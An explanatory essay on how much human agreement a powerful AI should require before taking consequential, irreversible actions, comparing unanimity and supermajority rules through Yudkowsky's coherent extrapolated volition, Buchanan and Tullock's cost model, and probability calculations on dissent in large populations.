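# Supermajority thresholds in place of unanimity for consequential AI decisions

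## What does it mean for an AI to act only when enough people agree?

Under a consent rule, an artificial intelligence (AI) may take a consequential action only if enough people agree to it. The idea draws on research from the early 2000s about what a machine far more capable than its makers should aim at. It also draws on an older question in political theory about how many votes a collective decision should need. Most of the argument is about how many people are enough. Requiring everyone to agree lets a handful of people block any action, while requiring only a simple majority lets that majority sacrifice the rest. Supermajority rules require a large share of people to agree, but not all, and their defenders often add individual rights that no vote can remove.

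Suppose an AI has designed a mosquito that cannot carry malaria and that passes this trait to nearly all of its offspring. A few releases would spread the trait through the wild population and end malaria. The new mosquito would also change the wetlands where it breeds, in ways nobody can fully forecast, and no one could undo the release. Parents in the worst-hit districts want the mosquito released tomorrow. Some people who fish the wetlands oppose the release, as do some people far away who think humans should not genetically alter a wild species.

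No law or custom settles the matter, because nobody had the choice until the AI came up with the mosquito. Its designers could not have written down the right answer in advance either. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early proposal for what a superintelligent machine should do, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that any fixed list of principles would leave out things that matter. People care about hundreds of things, and an AI given only ten of them would override the others. It might, for instance, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. The programmers also have no right to decide for everyone, since, in Yudkowsky's words, they "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

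An AI that acts only where people's values agree would rely less on its programmers' opinions, but it would also do less. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the examples of paperclips and pizza. Nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People would not agree on the best pizza topping, so it should leave toppings alone. Eradicating mosquitoes is a harder case, since most people might want it and the rest have serious reasons not to. A wrong decision also does more harm here than in a parliament, because, as *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out, nobody in ordinary politics can suddenly start oppressing 49% of the population without losing or risking anything.

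The *threshold*, written q, is the share of people who must agree before the AI acts. Under a *unanimity rule*, q equals 1, and the AI acts only if everyone whose agreement counts agrees. A *supermajority rule* has a threshold above one half and below 1, and a threshold of roughly 90% or more amounts to near-unanimity. The *default* is what happens when agreement falls short of the threshold, which here means that the AI does not release the mosquito.

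That default is not neutral, because children go on catching malaria and whoever made inaction the default contributed to that. Farzulla (2026) argues more generally in *The Axiom of Consent* that inaction still selects an outcome, so the people who designed the default and decided how to treat those who never respond are part of the decision procedure.

### The rule in symbols

Farzulla also gives the threshold an exact form. Let s<sub>i</sub> be the stake of person i, meaning how much the decision exposes that person to its consequences, and let c<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the person consents and 0 if not. The rule authorises the action when

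$$\sum_i s_i c_i \;\ge\; q \sum_i s_i .$$

The people who consent must together hold at least a fraction q of the total stake. (Farzulla writes θ for the threshold.) People with no stake add nothing to either the consenting stake or the total.

The choice of weights can change the decision. Suppose 900 of a region's 1,000 people live in towns and get a stake of 1 each. The other 100 fish the wetlands and might lose their living, so they get a stake of 9 each. If every townsperson consents and every fisher refuses, 90% of the people are in favour, but they hold only 900 of the 1,800 stakes. With q at 0.9, a head count would let the release go ahead and a stake-weighted count would stop it. But the townspeople have children who may die of malaria. If they also get a stake of 9 each, the consenting share of the stakes rises to 90%.

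Farzulla acknowledges that the weights are a matter of judgment. Stakes can be uncertain or impossible to compare, people may exaggerate them, and a monetary figure can leave out dignity or irreversible harm. He proposes recomputing the result under every plausible set of weights and calling the case unresolved if the verdict changes. The mosquito case is unresolved by that test. He also wants the list of affected people to come from a forecast of who will bear the consequences rather than a count of who complains, because people who are harmed later may be silent when the vote is held, and in a decision about an ecosystem they could be most of those affected.

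A second difficulty is how to count people who don't answer. Suppose everyone has an equal stake, and 70% say yes, 5% say no and 25% never answer. The consenting share is 95% if silence counts as a yes and 70% if it counts as a no, so a 90% threshold is met under the first rule but not the second. Unanimity leaves less to argue about because, according to Farzulla, one affected person whose answer is unknown is enough to prevent a verified yes.

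At q = 1 the weights also stop mattering, because anyone with any stake has a veto. If 999 of the 1,000 people consent and one fisher refuses, the action fails even though the consenting share is 99.5%.

Farzulla thinks unanimity is the only threshold that satisfies the principle behind the rule, which he calls the Axiom of Consent: no commitment should bind anyone who did not authorise it. Any lower threshold explicitly relaxes that principle. Even a 90% rule differs in kind from unanimity, because it binds the people it outvotes without their consent. He accepts that institutions can have good reasons to choose lower thresholds, and cites the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock on why they do. But those reasons do not mean the fishers agreed, so a defender of a supermajority rule must justify it to them on other grounds.

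This position is awkward, as Farzulla's own remark about defaults shows. If one fisher's refusal stops the release, the parents have to live with malaria without having authorised that. A strict defender of unanimity can reply that leaving the world as it was commits nobody to anything. That reply is more convincing when the AI is proposing to build a monument than when it is withholding a cure.

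Stake-weighting does not protect rights either. If an individual has a protected right, one that no level of agreement among others can override, Farzulla would exclude every action that violates it before the count begins. Otherwise a large enough sum of small benefits could authorise the violation.

### Agreement that people give and agreement that an AI predicts

Farzulla's rule counts acts, such as a vote or a signed delegation. Collecting one from everybody is slow, and people often accept or refuse because they have a fact wrong. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects what he said but leaves him disappointed. In a sense, he wanted box B all along, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his volition.

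Suppose a woman in the wetlands votes against releasing the new mosquito because she has heard, wrongly, that it spreads a worse fever. Counting expressed agreement puts her among the refusals, but counting predicted agreement, meaning what she would say if she knew the facts, may put her among those in favour.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on predicted agreement among people. The AI would model how every living person's wishes would develop if that person knew more, had more time to think, had become more like the person they hope to be, and had done this growing up in the company of others. It would act where the developed wishes coincide and leave options open where humanity's course is not yet predictable. If the wishes proved too chaotic to model, it would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way. Coherence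 depends on how strong and settled wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so strong and settled opposition from 10% of humanity might cancel a faint, muddled preference of 60%. Yudkowsky called this a working draft that he might scrap within a year. Arbital describes CEV as an ideal for builders who already know how to aim an AI at very complicated targets, and advises against it for a first AI.

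The weight of a predicted yes depends on how far the AI had to extrapolate to reach it, which Yudkowsky calls distance. The woman who had heard about the fever would change her mind after a short conversation. The distance is much greater if the AI predicts that, after decades of study, she would come to see the wetlands in a way that her present self finds incomprehensible. When one person helps another, Yudkowsky thinks the helper should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, and should accept the friend's decision if the friend hears the argument and still disagrees. His reasons are that people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He does not hold a powerful AI to the same limit, because an AI that carried out a fatal wish merely because its owner insisted would be a kind of murder weapon. Better prediction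 answers his first reason, but it does little about the second as long as people with plans of their own build and direct the AI.

Farzulla argues that even a perfect prediction of what people want would not amount to consent. A benevolent controller can closely share people's aims without their having appointed it, and a decision that matches what they wanted does not prove that they had a say. "Ninety per cent agree" can therefore mean that 90% of people said yes or that the AI predicts they would. Predicting agreement is much easier than holding a vote, but nobody can check a prediction by recounting ballots.

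### A bar too high and a bar too low

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does not set a value for q, the level of agreement required before the AI acts. Yudkowsky treats agreement as a matter of degree and would let the required consensus vary with what the AI proposes to do, but whoever builds the system has to specify how much is enough. A long argument on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, focused on this missing threshold.

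In *All of gRR's Comments + Replies*, gRR wanted to require unanimity. The AI would remove threats to humanity's existence, which gRR assumed everyone's extrapolated volition would endorse, and do nothing else until everyone's extrapolated volition agreed on it. Critics doubted that even survival would get unanimous support, since some religious believers want the world to end. gRR answered that such people are factually mistaken and that extrapolation would correct them.

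A critic in the same discussion argued that if the AI needs too much consensus, a small "deathist" minority, who believe that death is good for people, can block a cure for ageing. With too low a threshold, the AI would not object if 99% of people agreed to kill the other 1% for fun and profit. The critic added that the same rule could fail in both ways, on different questions.

If everyone has an equal stake, a threshold of q lets any group larger than a fraction 1 − q of the population block an action, while everyone else can overrule a group of that size or smaller. With q at 0.99 and a population of eight billion, blocking an action takes more than 80 million people. Lowering q allows the cure to go ahead despite opposition from a larger number of deathists, but it also exposes a larger minority to the remaining majority, so no single value of q removes both dangers.

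Weighing how strongly people feel helps in the easy cases. The 1% would presumably mind dying more than the 99% would enjoy killing them, and Arbital similarly argues that a small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it when the rest hardly care. But a deathist may feel strongly too. Arbital also concedes that if 90% of humanity wanted badly enough to rule over artificial people and hurt them, their wishes could outweigh even a determined minority. Counting intensity changes who wins, but someone still has to decide how much is enough.

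Unanimity does not always protect the 1% either. It stops the AI from killing them, but it also stops the AI from defending them against the other 99%, because a rescue is also an action and the would-be killers will not agree to it. The critics pressed gRR on a version of this in which 80% of humanity is set on killing the other 20%. gRR thought it hard to imagine a resource that would lead even one person's extrapolated volition to want killing, but accepted that if it did happen, and no consensus forbade it, the AI would stand aside. gRR preferred this to an AI that forced one side's values on the other. This position is consistent, and it means that a high threshold protects people from the AI much better than from one another.

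The critic who stated the dilemma also argued, probably more importantly, that CEV cannot define sufficient consensus for itself, because it needs that definition before it can first run. The builders could choose a starting threshold and let the AI revise it later, but the threshold could then drift until the AI does nothing or forbids nothing. The critic thought this might turn out worse than fixing a less correct threshold at the start and leaving it alone.

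Yudkowsky grants that the programmers must choose the starting point, even if humanity later replaces it: "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He also sees the risk of a starting rule that nobody can change. If any change needs 95% agreement, then so does a proposal to lower the requirement to 90%. He considers letting a sufficiently strong win rewrite the starting rules entirely, but this leaves open how strong the win must be.

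So people have to settle the threshold by an argument that doesn't rely on the threshold itself, which may be easier before they know what the AI will propose. Arbital compares CEV to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can still agree on the experimental method, especially before they know the result. A parent and a fisher who have not yet heard of the mosquito are in a similar position. Either might one day be outvoted, or need something that a few others refuse. Buchanan and Tullock started with people in this position and had them compare what they expect to lose from decisions made against their will (external costs) with the time, bargaining and delay needed to reach agreement (decision costs).

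## Why did Buchanan and Tullock think the best rule usually falls short of unanimity?

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. They answered from the point of view of a self-interested person who will have to live under the rule. If agreement took no time or effort to reach, that person would choose unanimity and never suffer from a decision they opposed. But agreement takes time and bargaining, and a great deal of both when it has to include everyone. For most decisions, the person does better to accept a lower threshold and lose some of the votes.

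The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell saw the same trade-off in 1896. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) explains his argument that a unanimity rule for taxes and public goods would guarantee everyone benefits in line with the tax they paid. He then relaxed the rule to approximate unanimity, which *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*, a biographical entry on Libertarianism.org, puts at three quarters or seven eighths of the votes. He still recognized that only true unanimity would ensure that nobody paid for activities they were unwilling to support.

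Buchanan and Tullock drew each side of this trade-off as a curve and looked for the threshold at which the sum of the two curves is lowest. In the preface, they credit Tullock with the central model and Buchanan with emphasizing unanimity's special place in it.

### Why the two curves have their shapes

The person choosing the rule expects a long series of decisions and cannot predict which side they will be on in any of them. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter that sets out the model, Buchanan and Tullock compare this person to a player who helps set the rules of a game before anyone knows whom each rule will favour. Such a player wants rules that suit the average player.

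The first curve shows the external costs this person expects. It is highest when any single member can commit the whole group. Suppose a town pays for its roads out of a property tax and repairs any street when one resident asks. Each resident pays a small part of the cost of repairing their own street and gets most of the benefit, so everyone asks and the town spends far too much on roads. As more residents have to agree, fewer unwelcome repairs go through and the expected loss falls. It reaches zero when everyone has to agree, because people will not agree to a decision that harms them.

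A group that requires unanimity can still act when its members' interests differ, because those who gain from a decision can pay those who lose. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter, gives the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the surrounding houses. If the smoke does more damage than the equipment to remove it would cost, the householders can offer to pay for the equipment, and both they and the factory's owners will agree.

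The second curve shows decision costs, which rise with the threshold. At a low threshold, if one member of a proposed majority demands too much, the others can turn to someone outside it, so hard bargaining rarely works. Under unanimity, everyone must agree, so each person can try to claim the whole benefit of the agreement in exchange for consent. Buchanan and Tullock thought this would make agreement almost impossible in a large group. They also counted the value of all the bargains that never happen as a decision cost, and with that included, they thought the total might approach infinity.

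Reaching agreement takes much less effort once the group can do without a few people's consent. Buchanan and Tullock's eighth chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, gives the example of towns where an owner may depart from the zoning plan unless 20% of the neighbouring owners protest. Under such a rule, even a stubborn neighbour tends to accept a fair offer, because one protest alone can't block the change.

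Decision costs also grow with the size of the population. A majority requires 51 people in a country of 100 voters and 501 in a country of 1,000, but a hostile decision may hurt any one person about as much in either country. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the larger country will normally choose a lower threshold for the same kind of decision. By that reasoning, a vote of all humanity should have a very low threshold, unless something makes agreement far easier to reach.

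### Where the sum is lowest

Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves without giving equations. Two simple functions with roughly the right shapes show how the minimum works, though they are only an illustration and other functions would give other thresholds. Let x = 1 − q be the share of people whose agreement the group can do without. Let external costs be S times x, so that they fall steadily to zero at unanimity, and let decision costs be c divided by x, so that they grow without limit as x shrinks. The total is

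$$T(x) = Sx + \frac{c}{x}.$$

It is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$S - \frac{c}{x^2} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \sqrt{c/S}.$$

With S = 25 and c = 1, x is 0.2 and the best threshold is 80%.

| Threshold (q) | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 60% | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
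| 95% | 1.25 | 20 | 21.25 |
| 99% | 0.25 | 100 | 100.25 |

Setting the threshold ten points too high is a worse mistake here than setting it ten points too low, because it adds 2.5 to the total rather than 0.8. If agreement were easier to reach, or if the people outvoted lost more, the threshold with the lowest total would be closer to unanimity.

The group also has to ask whether to decide the matter collectively at all. Suppose leaving it to individuals would cost each person 12.5. A collective decision then costs less only if the threshold is between 60% and 90%. If leaving it to individuals costs less than 10, no threshold makes a collective decision worthwhile. Buchanan and Tullock make the same point with a diagram. Nobody can therefore sensibly hand a class of decisions to a group, or to an AI acting for one, without knowing what the threshold will be.

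Nothing special happens in the table at 50%. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason for simple majority to be the best rule for more than a few kinds of decision, and thought anyone who disagreed had to show that one of the curves bends sharply at the midpoint. The economist Dennis Mueller later proposed such a bend, arguing that any threshold of half or less invites endless reversals. If 40 votes out of 100 are enough, 43 people can pass a tax for road repairs and 45 others can then repeal it. Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, reply that some low thresholds apply to making a decision but not to reversing it. Four of the nine justices on the US Supreme Court can agree to hear a case, and the other five cannot then cancel it. A second vote could not undo the release of a malaria-proof mosquito either, so Mueller's argument gives simple majority no advantage there.

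### Which decisions should need nearly everyone

Buchanan and Tullock expected a rational person to want different thresholds for different kinds of decisions, because the curves differ. They set the highest threshold for changes to human and property rights that a community has already defined and accepted. A person who could lose a home or a livelihood to a vote gains little protection when the threshold moves from 60% to 70%, so external costs stay high until the rule comes close to unanimity. The person will accept a great deal of bargaining for that protection, or may prefer that the group not decide such matters at all. Buchanan and Tullock's practical example is the zoning rule with its 20% protest, so "near-consensus" could mean as little as 80%.

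Lower thresholds suit most of what governments usually do. Buchanan and Tullock's examples include providing police, making sure that children go to school, removing fire hazards and clearing the places where mosquitoes breed. Draining a neighbour's ditch to control a disease does the neighbour little harm. But releasing a new mosquito that changes the wetlands could end a fishing community's way of life, so for the fishers it belongs with changes to rights, even if it targets the same disease.

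This protection covers whatever rights people already hold, including unjust ones. Wicksell was more careful about this. Brennan (2012), in *Politics-as-exchange and The Calculus of Consent*, points out that Wicksell thought agreement could make a tax just only if property was already justly distributed.

### Why the rule itself needs everyone's agreement

According to Essential Scholars (2023), Buchanan wanted everyone to agree to the constitution, and he reasoned that once people saw that constant unanimity was impractical, they would all agree to conditions under which fewer votes were enough. This gives Buchanan and Tullock a reply to Farzulla's complaint that a supermajority binds people who never authorised the action. They can answer that a fisher who loses the vote on releasing the mosquito had already agreed to the rule that allowed the release.

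Full agreement is more plausible at this stage because people who cannot tell which side they will be on have little reason to push for a rule that favours one side. According to Buchanan and Tullock, to gain from a biased rule a person would have to, among other things, foresee which issues will come up, know how the ordinary rule would settle them, expect to gain more from the biased rule on those issues than they would lose on others, and persuade everyone else to accept it. Persuading everyone else is the hardest of these. People will still disagree about how well each rule works, but discussion can narrow these disagreements.

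Like Yudkowsky's programmers, Buchanan and Tullock need a starting point, so they assume unanimity at the highest level "without elaboration" rather than prove that everyone would agree. *The Rule of Unanimity* concedes in a footnote that sharp differences between people could prevent it. Brennan also recalls David Hume's observation that people have generally never endorsed the constitution they live under. So the agreement is mostly a prediction about what a rational person would accept, and Farzulla denies that even a perfect prediction amounts to consent. An AI's builders could ask people to approve the rule before it takes effect, but if they insisted on unanimity, a single refusal would leave them with no rule.

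Brennan also questions adding the two costs together. People take on decision costs voluntarily when they join a negotiation, while others impose external costs on them. If being forced is bad in itself, external costs should count for more and the best threshold lies closer to unanimity. Counting external costs double in the example raises the best threshold from 80% to about 86%. Brennan notes that an economist could reply that the cost a person expects already includes any dislike of coercion. Some decision costs are also involuntary, because children who never agreed to the delay catch malaria while the parents and the fishers negotiate.

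### When the curves bend the other way

The argument against requiring unanimity depends on the shapes of the cost curves. In the example, raising the threshold from 99% to 100% reduces external costs by 0.25 but increases decision costs without limit. If the last few people were easy to win over, unanimity could be the best rule.

Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, works out when the best rule falls short of unanimity. In the standard model, each extra person whose agreement is required reduces external costs by less than the one before and raises decision costs by more. Both curves are then convex, and their sum is lowest at one point between the extremes. Nguyen reverses both assumptions. External costs may hold steady and then fall sharply near unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock said they do for property rights. Decision costs may rise more and more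 slowly, because people find it easier to join when many others already have. Both curves are then concave, and the best rule is at one extreme or the other, which economists call a *corner solution*.

For instance, let external costs be 10√(1 − q) and decision costs 8√q, where q is the share of the group that must agree. The total is 10 when the rule requires nobody's agreement, about 12.7 at 50% and 8 at unanimity, which is the lowest total for any rule. If decision costs are 12√q instead, the total is lowest when the rule requires nobody's agreement.

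Nguyen reads the low end of the scale as leaving the matter to private choice, but in Buchanan and Tullock's model the low end lets any one person commit everybody. The difference matters for an AI because one that needs nobody's agreement is unlikely to leave everybody alone. A unanimity rule protects people only if they can safely refuse. In Nguyen's example, Communist parties passed proposals almost unanimously, partly because members could see one another's votes and risked their careers if they broke with the party line.

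There can also be several best rules. If each step towards unanimity adds exactly as much decision cost as it removes in external cost, the total cost is the same at every threshold, so all thresholds are equally good. Nguyen grants that this case is unrealistic, but less extreme cost curves can also have more than one lowest point. People then need a reason besides cost to choose between those thresholds.

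Neither possibility seems very likely for a vote of all humanity. The last people to agree would have to be the easiest to persuade, but they are more likely to be those with the deepest objections or the most to gain from holding out. Simulations by Dougherty and colleagues support a threshold below unanimity, though the best threshold varied considerably with their assumptions. They gave 100 voters a series of proposals, each better on average than the last, and imposed a small cost on everyone for each round until one passed. The best threshold for a typical voter was 95 out of 100 when the proposals improved quickly, and 82 when the improvements shrank from round to round. For the group that fared worst under the first proposal, the best thresholds were 99 and 88. Raising the cost of each round tenfold lowered the best thresholds considerably.

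High thresholds helped in these runs because they made the group wait for a better proposal. Wicksell similarly thought that some public projects that could not win even a majority under ordinary taxes might win near-unanimous support if legislators divided the cost differently.

Waiting can also make things worse. In another run, each new proposal was better for half the voters and worse for the rest. An early, fairly mild version passed under low thresholds. A later, harsher one passed under thresholds between 40 and 50, so external costs rose with the threshold. Above 50, nothing passed. A higher threshold protects people only if drafters have to improve the next proposal for those who refuse.

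### Harm from doing nothing

External costs come from what other people do, but Brian Barry (1965) and Douglas Rae (1975) objected that people are also harmed by what a group fails to do. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae argued that universal consent is logically unattainable, because doing nothing would need everyone's consent too. The parents, for example, never agreed to go on living with malaria. Unanimity lets the fishers block any action they dislike, but it doesn't let the parents block inaction.

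Rae and Michael Taylor showed in 1969 that simple majority is the best rule if people lose as much when an action they want is blocked as when an action they oppose passes. Unanimity is best only for someone who expects to lose much more from unwanted action than from unwanted inaction.

Buchanan and Tullock can reply that their model already includes this harm. *The Rule of Unanimity* treats a failure to take beneficial collective action as a failure to remove an external cost. They also wanted decision costs to include the bargains that never happen. Malaria deaths during a long negotiation would count as a cost of the high threshold. In the example, if these deaths raise c from 1 to 4, the best threshold falls from 80% to 60%.

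This reply works. It strengthens their case for stopping short of unanimity but weakens their separate claim that unanimity is the ideal and every other rule a practical compromise. They based that claim on the first curve alone, with decision costs set to zero. If decision costs include children dying of malaria, setting them to zero leaves out much of what the parents care about.

Payments do not fully solve this problem. Without bargaining costs, the parents could in principle pay the fishers to accept the release, and everyone would agree. But the parents may be too poor to offer enough. Buchanan and Tullock say of the factory that if no scheme of compensation could win everyone's agreement, the harm is "only apparent and not real". If we applied that test to the wetlands, whether the parents' loss counted as real would depend on how much money they had.

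Cebula and Kafoglis (1982), in *In Search of Optimum "Relative Unanimity"*, add inaction to the model. They replace the time and effort of bargaining with the falling chance that the group decides anything, and weigh it against the gains from including more people. If the loss from inaction rises at an increasing rate as the threshold goes up, the best rule lies between simple majority and unanimity. If the loss always rises more steeply than the gains, simple majority is best. If it always rises less steeply, unanimity is best. They conclude that Rae described a special case of this more general model, essentially the one in which simple majority is best. That conclusion is fair, but applying the model to a particular decision requires an estimate of the loss from inaction, which is large in the case of malaria.

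Leaving out the effects of inaction can make external costs look misleadingly low. When Dougherty and colleagues simulated a single yes-or-no vote among 100 people, external costs fell to roughly zero at every threshold above about 60, so these thresholds looked equally good. This happened because the proposal almost never passed. Nobody lost anything when it failed, and the calculation did not include what people would have gained if it had passed.

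### A single decision that nobody can undo

Buchanan and Tullock describe a person choosing a voting rule by weighing the times they will win against the times they will lose. *The Rule of Unanimity* says this comparison is "made possible by the chain of separate choices that is anticipated". Releasing the mosquito is a single choice that may never come up again, so the comparison may not be possible there.

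Suppose a group makes 100 decisions, and each one gives 90% of the people a gain of 1 and the other 10% a loss of 3. If the losers change at random, each person can expect about 90 wins and 10 losses, for a net gain of about 60, and almost nobody loses overall. If the same people lose every time, each of them loses 300 while everyone else gains 100. If there is only one decision, 10% of the people lose 3 and have no later chance to recover it.

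Someone choosing the rule for that single decision can still calculate an average. Before they know their side, they have a nine-in-ten chance of gaining 1 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 3, for an average gain of 0.6. So the model can work without a chain of decisions, as long as people are uncertain which side they will be on and are content with a good average. The average is a reasonable guide over a long chain because most people end up close to it, but not for one irreversible decision, where each person either gains 1 or loses 3.

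People who dislike risk may therefore want a higher threshold for it. *The Disunity of Unanimity* describes three people who have to divide a fixed sum. If they dislike risk, each prefers a rule that guarantees them a place in the bargain to one that might leave them out, at least until bargaining becomes so difficult that they fail to agree on things they all want. But the risk-averse parent has a reason to want a lower threshold, since a child's death from malaria is just as irreversible as the change to the wetlands. Irreversibility is a reason for more caution about acting only if the harm from acting is harder to undo than the harm from waiting.

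People may also know which side they will be on when they choose the rule. By the time the AI has designed the mosquito, people already know whether they fish. Choosing the rule earlier helps, but people still know their religion, their country and roughly how rich they are, which may predict their votes on many things an AI could propose. Buchanan and Tullock admit that their analysis has "little relevance" for a society where class, race or religion divides people so sharply that they can foresee the coalitions, and where one coalition already has the advantage. They add that the problem is smaller where people can move between groups.

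*The Costs of Decision-Making* suggests that divided communities will have trouble with any threshold. Bargaining is harder among people who differ, so near-unanimity is hardest for them to reach, but they also have the most reason to fear a lower threshold. Buchanan and Tullock recommend that such communities decide fewer things collectively. They suggest that India, Switzerland and the United States should leave to private choice many activities that Sweden could sensibly run in common. An AI could follow that advice for much of what it does and let each person choose. It could not do so with the mosquito, because any change to the wetlands would affect everyone who depends on them.

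If the same rule governs many AI decisions, a fisher who loses the vote on the mosquito might win on the next ten proposals. This defence of a supermajority works only if the losers can still take part in later decisions and benefit from them, so it fails for an action that kills the people who voted against it or leaves them permanently without power.

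## How few dissenters can block everyone, and what threshold gets past them?

Buchanan and Tullock blamed bargaining for making unanimity so hard to reach in a large group. It would be hard to reach even if nobody bargained and everyone answered honestly at once. Suppose each person refuses a proposal with probability e, independently of everyone else. The probability that all n people agree is

$$P(\text{all agree}) = (1-e)^n .$$

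When e is 1%, a group of 10 agrees unanimously 90% of the time and a group of 100 does so 37% of the time. A group of 1,000 agrees unanimously about once in 23,000 attempts.

| Number of people | Each refuses with probability 1% | With probability 0.1% | With probability one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 99.9% |
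| 1 million | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 37% |
| 8 billion | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

If one person in a million refuses, about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people will refuse. For an even chance of unanimous agreement, each person's probability of refusing would have to fall to about one in 11.5 billion.

This is a problem for gRR's unanimity rule. Extrapolation might correct nearly everyone who has a fact wrong, but if it missed one person in a million, 8,000 people would still block the action. The AI also makes mistakes. If it wrongly predicts that one person in a million would refuse, it will count 8,000 refusals of a proposal that everyone's extrapolated volition accepts.

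### How much slack a large population needs

A threshold of 99.999% allows 80,000 refusals among eight billion people, even though it sounds almost the same as unanimity. If one person in a million refuses, the AI should expect about 8,000 refusals, and chance will rarely move that number by more than a couple of hundred. A proposal that would almost certainly fail under unanimity would therefore almost certainly pass.

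In general, the share of people who refuse varies around e with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}},$$

which shrinks as the population grows. Take a proposal that each person refuses with probability 5%. In a group of 100, chance matters a good deal: the proposal passes a 90% threshold about 99% of the time, a 95% threshold about 62% of the time and unanimity less than 1% of the time. Among eight billion people, the standard deviation is about 0.0002 percentage points. A threshold of 94.9% will let the proposal through and a threshold of 95.1% will stop it. So in a large population the result depends only on whether support exceeds q.

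A threshold slightly below 100% would stop a few thousand isolated eccentrics from blocking a decision, so the AI's designers would not need to lower it to anywhere near 90%. They would need a much lower threshold if a sizeable share of humanity objected.

But people don't refuse independently. The fishers all depend on the same wetlands, and the members of a church may follow the same ruling on altering wild species. In an extreme case, the world consists of 100 blocs of 80 million people, each of which refuses as a body with probability 1%. Expected support is still 99%, but eight billion people now vote like a committee of 100. They reach unanimity 37% of the time, and they pass a 99% threshold, which allows one bloc to refuse, about 74% of the time. Correlation makes unanimity easier to reach, but when unanimity fails, at least 80 million people have refused.

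News can also move many people at once. Let Z stand for whatever they all hear about the mosquito before the vote, and let e(Z) be the share who refuse after hearing it. In a large population,

$$P(\text{pass}) \approx P\big(1-e(Z) > q\big).$$

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a rumour spreads that the mosquito carries a new fever. If it does, 12% of voters refuse the release, compared with 2% if the field trials go quietly. Average support is 96%, but the release would still fail a 95% threshold one time in five, however many people vote. The release would pass an 85% threshold with or without the rumour.

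An AI that predicts people's answers is also prone to correlated errors, because it probably uses the same model of human nature for everyone. If that model is wrong about how people feel about wild species, the AI could predict that all eight billion agree when hundreds of millions do not. A prediction of unanimous agreement may therefore reflect the model's assumptions more than people's actual views.

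### Outliers, holdouts and mistakes

An *outlier* sincerely refuses what almost everyone else accepts. One example is someone who thinks humans should never alter a wild species and would turn down any payment to say otherwise. A *holdout* refuses in order to be paid or appeased for agreeing, as some bondholders and landowners have done when a deal needed everyone's consent. Other people refuse because they misread the question or pressed the wrong button.

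As with the zoning protests, a threshold below unanimity weakens a lone holdout only if it leaves some margin. If 1,000 people vote under a 95% threshold, the proposal survives 50 refusals. If all 1,000 would sincerely accept it, a lone holdout gains nothing by refusing. But if 46 outliers refuse, the proposal can survive only four more refusals, so any five of the remaining voters can block it together and demand something in return for accepting it. A threshold set just low enough to get past the outliers therefore leaves the holdouts with much of their power.

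Mistaken answers limit how much agreement a poll can measure. In 2013 the American firm Public Policy Polling asked voters whether shape-shifting reptilian people control the world. About 4% said yes, 7% were not sure, and 88% said no. An AI that needed 90% agreement before assuming the claim was false would have had to leave the question open. Online panels of volunteers can have higher error rates. In 2022 the Pew Research Center asked such a panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of the adults under 30 said yes.

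Some of those people were joking, some were clicking through for the payment, and a few of the first group presumably do believe in the lizards. Whatever the mixture, a simple model shows the effect on a measured threshold. Let s be the true share of people who agree, and let a fraction r of all respondents give the opposite of their real answer. The measured share is

$$m = s(1-r) + (1-s)r .$$

If r is 4%, a statement that everybody accepts scores 96%, so no statement can pass a 97% threshold. A statement with 95% true support scores about 91%, so a designer who wants 95% of people to agree would have to accept that survey result.

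Applying that correction mechanically would be unsafe. The error rate differs between groups and between surveys, and some mistakes increase agreement. People who wrongly claim a submarine licence do so by answering yes, and someone who says yes to everything raises the score of any statement. The AI could ask each person who refused whether they meant it, but checking only the refusals would correct the mistaken noes and keep the mistaken yeses. Builders who want a proposal to pass also have a motive to dismiss the last few refusals as noise.

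### How many people to ask

Asking everyone is slow, so the AI's designers might survey a random sample instead. Suppose nobody in a sample of n people refuses. If true support were only q, that would happen with probability qⁿ. The designers can conclude with 95% confidence that support exceeds q once that probability falls to 5%, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln q}.$$

For q = 0.99, n is 299. The sample has to be larger if anyone in it refuses.

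| Support to show | No refusals | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 people | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A survey of about 300 people is cheap, but respondents' mistakes spoil the result. If 4% of respondents refuse by accident, the chance of getting 299 answers without a refusal is about one in 200,000, even when everybody agrees. An ordinary survey can therefore support a claim of 90% agreement fairly easily, but hardly ever a claim of 99%. The calculations also assume a random sample of the people whose consent counts, whereas surveys about AI mostly recruit volunteers online.

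### What people agree on about AI

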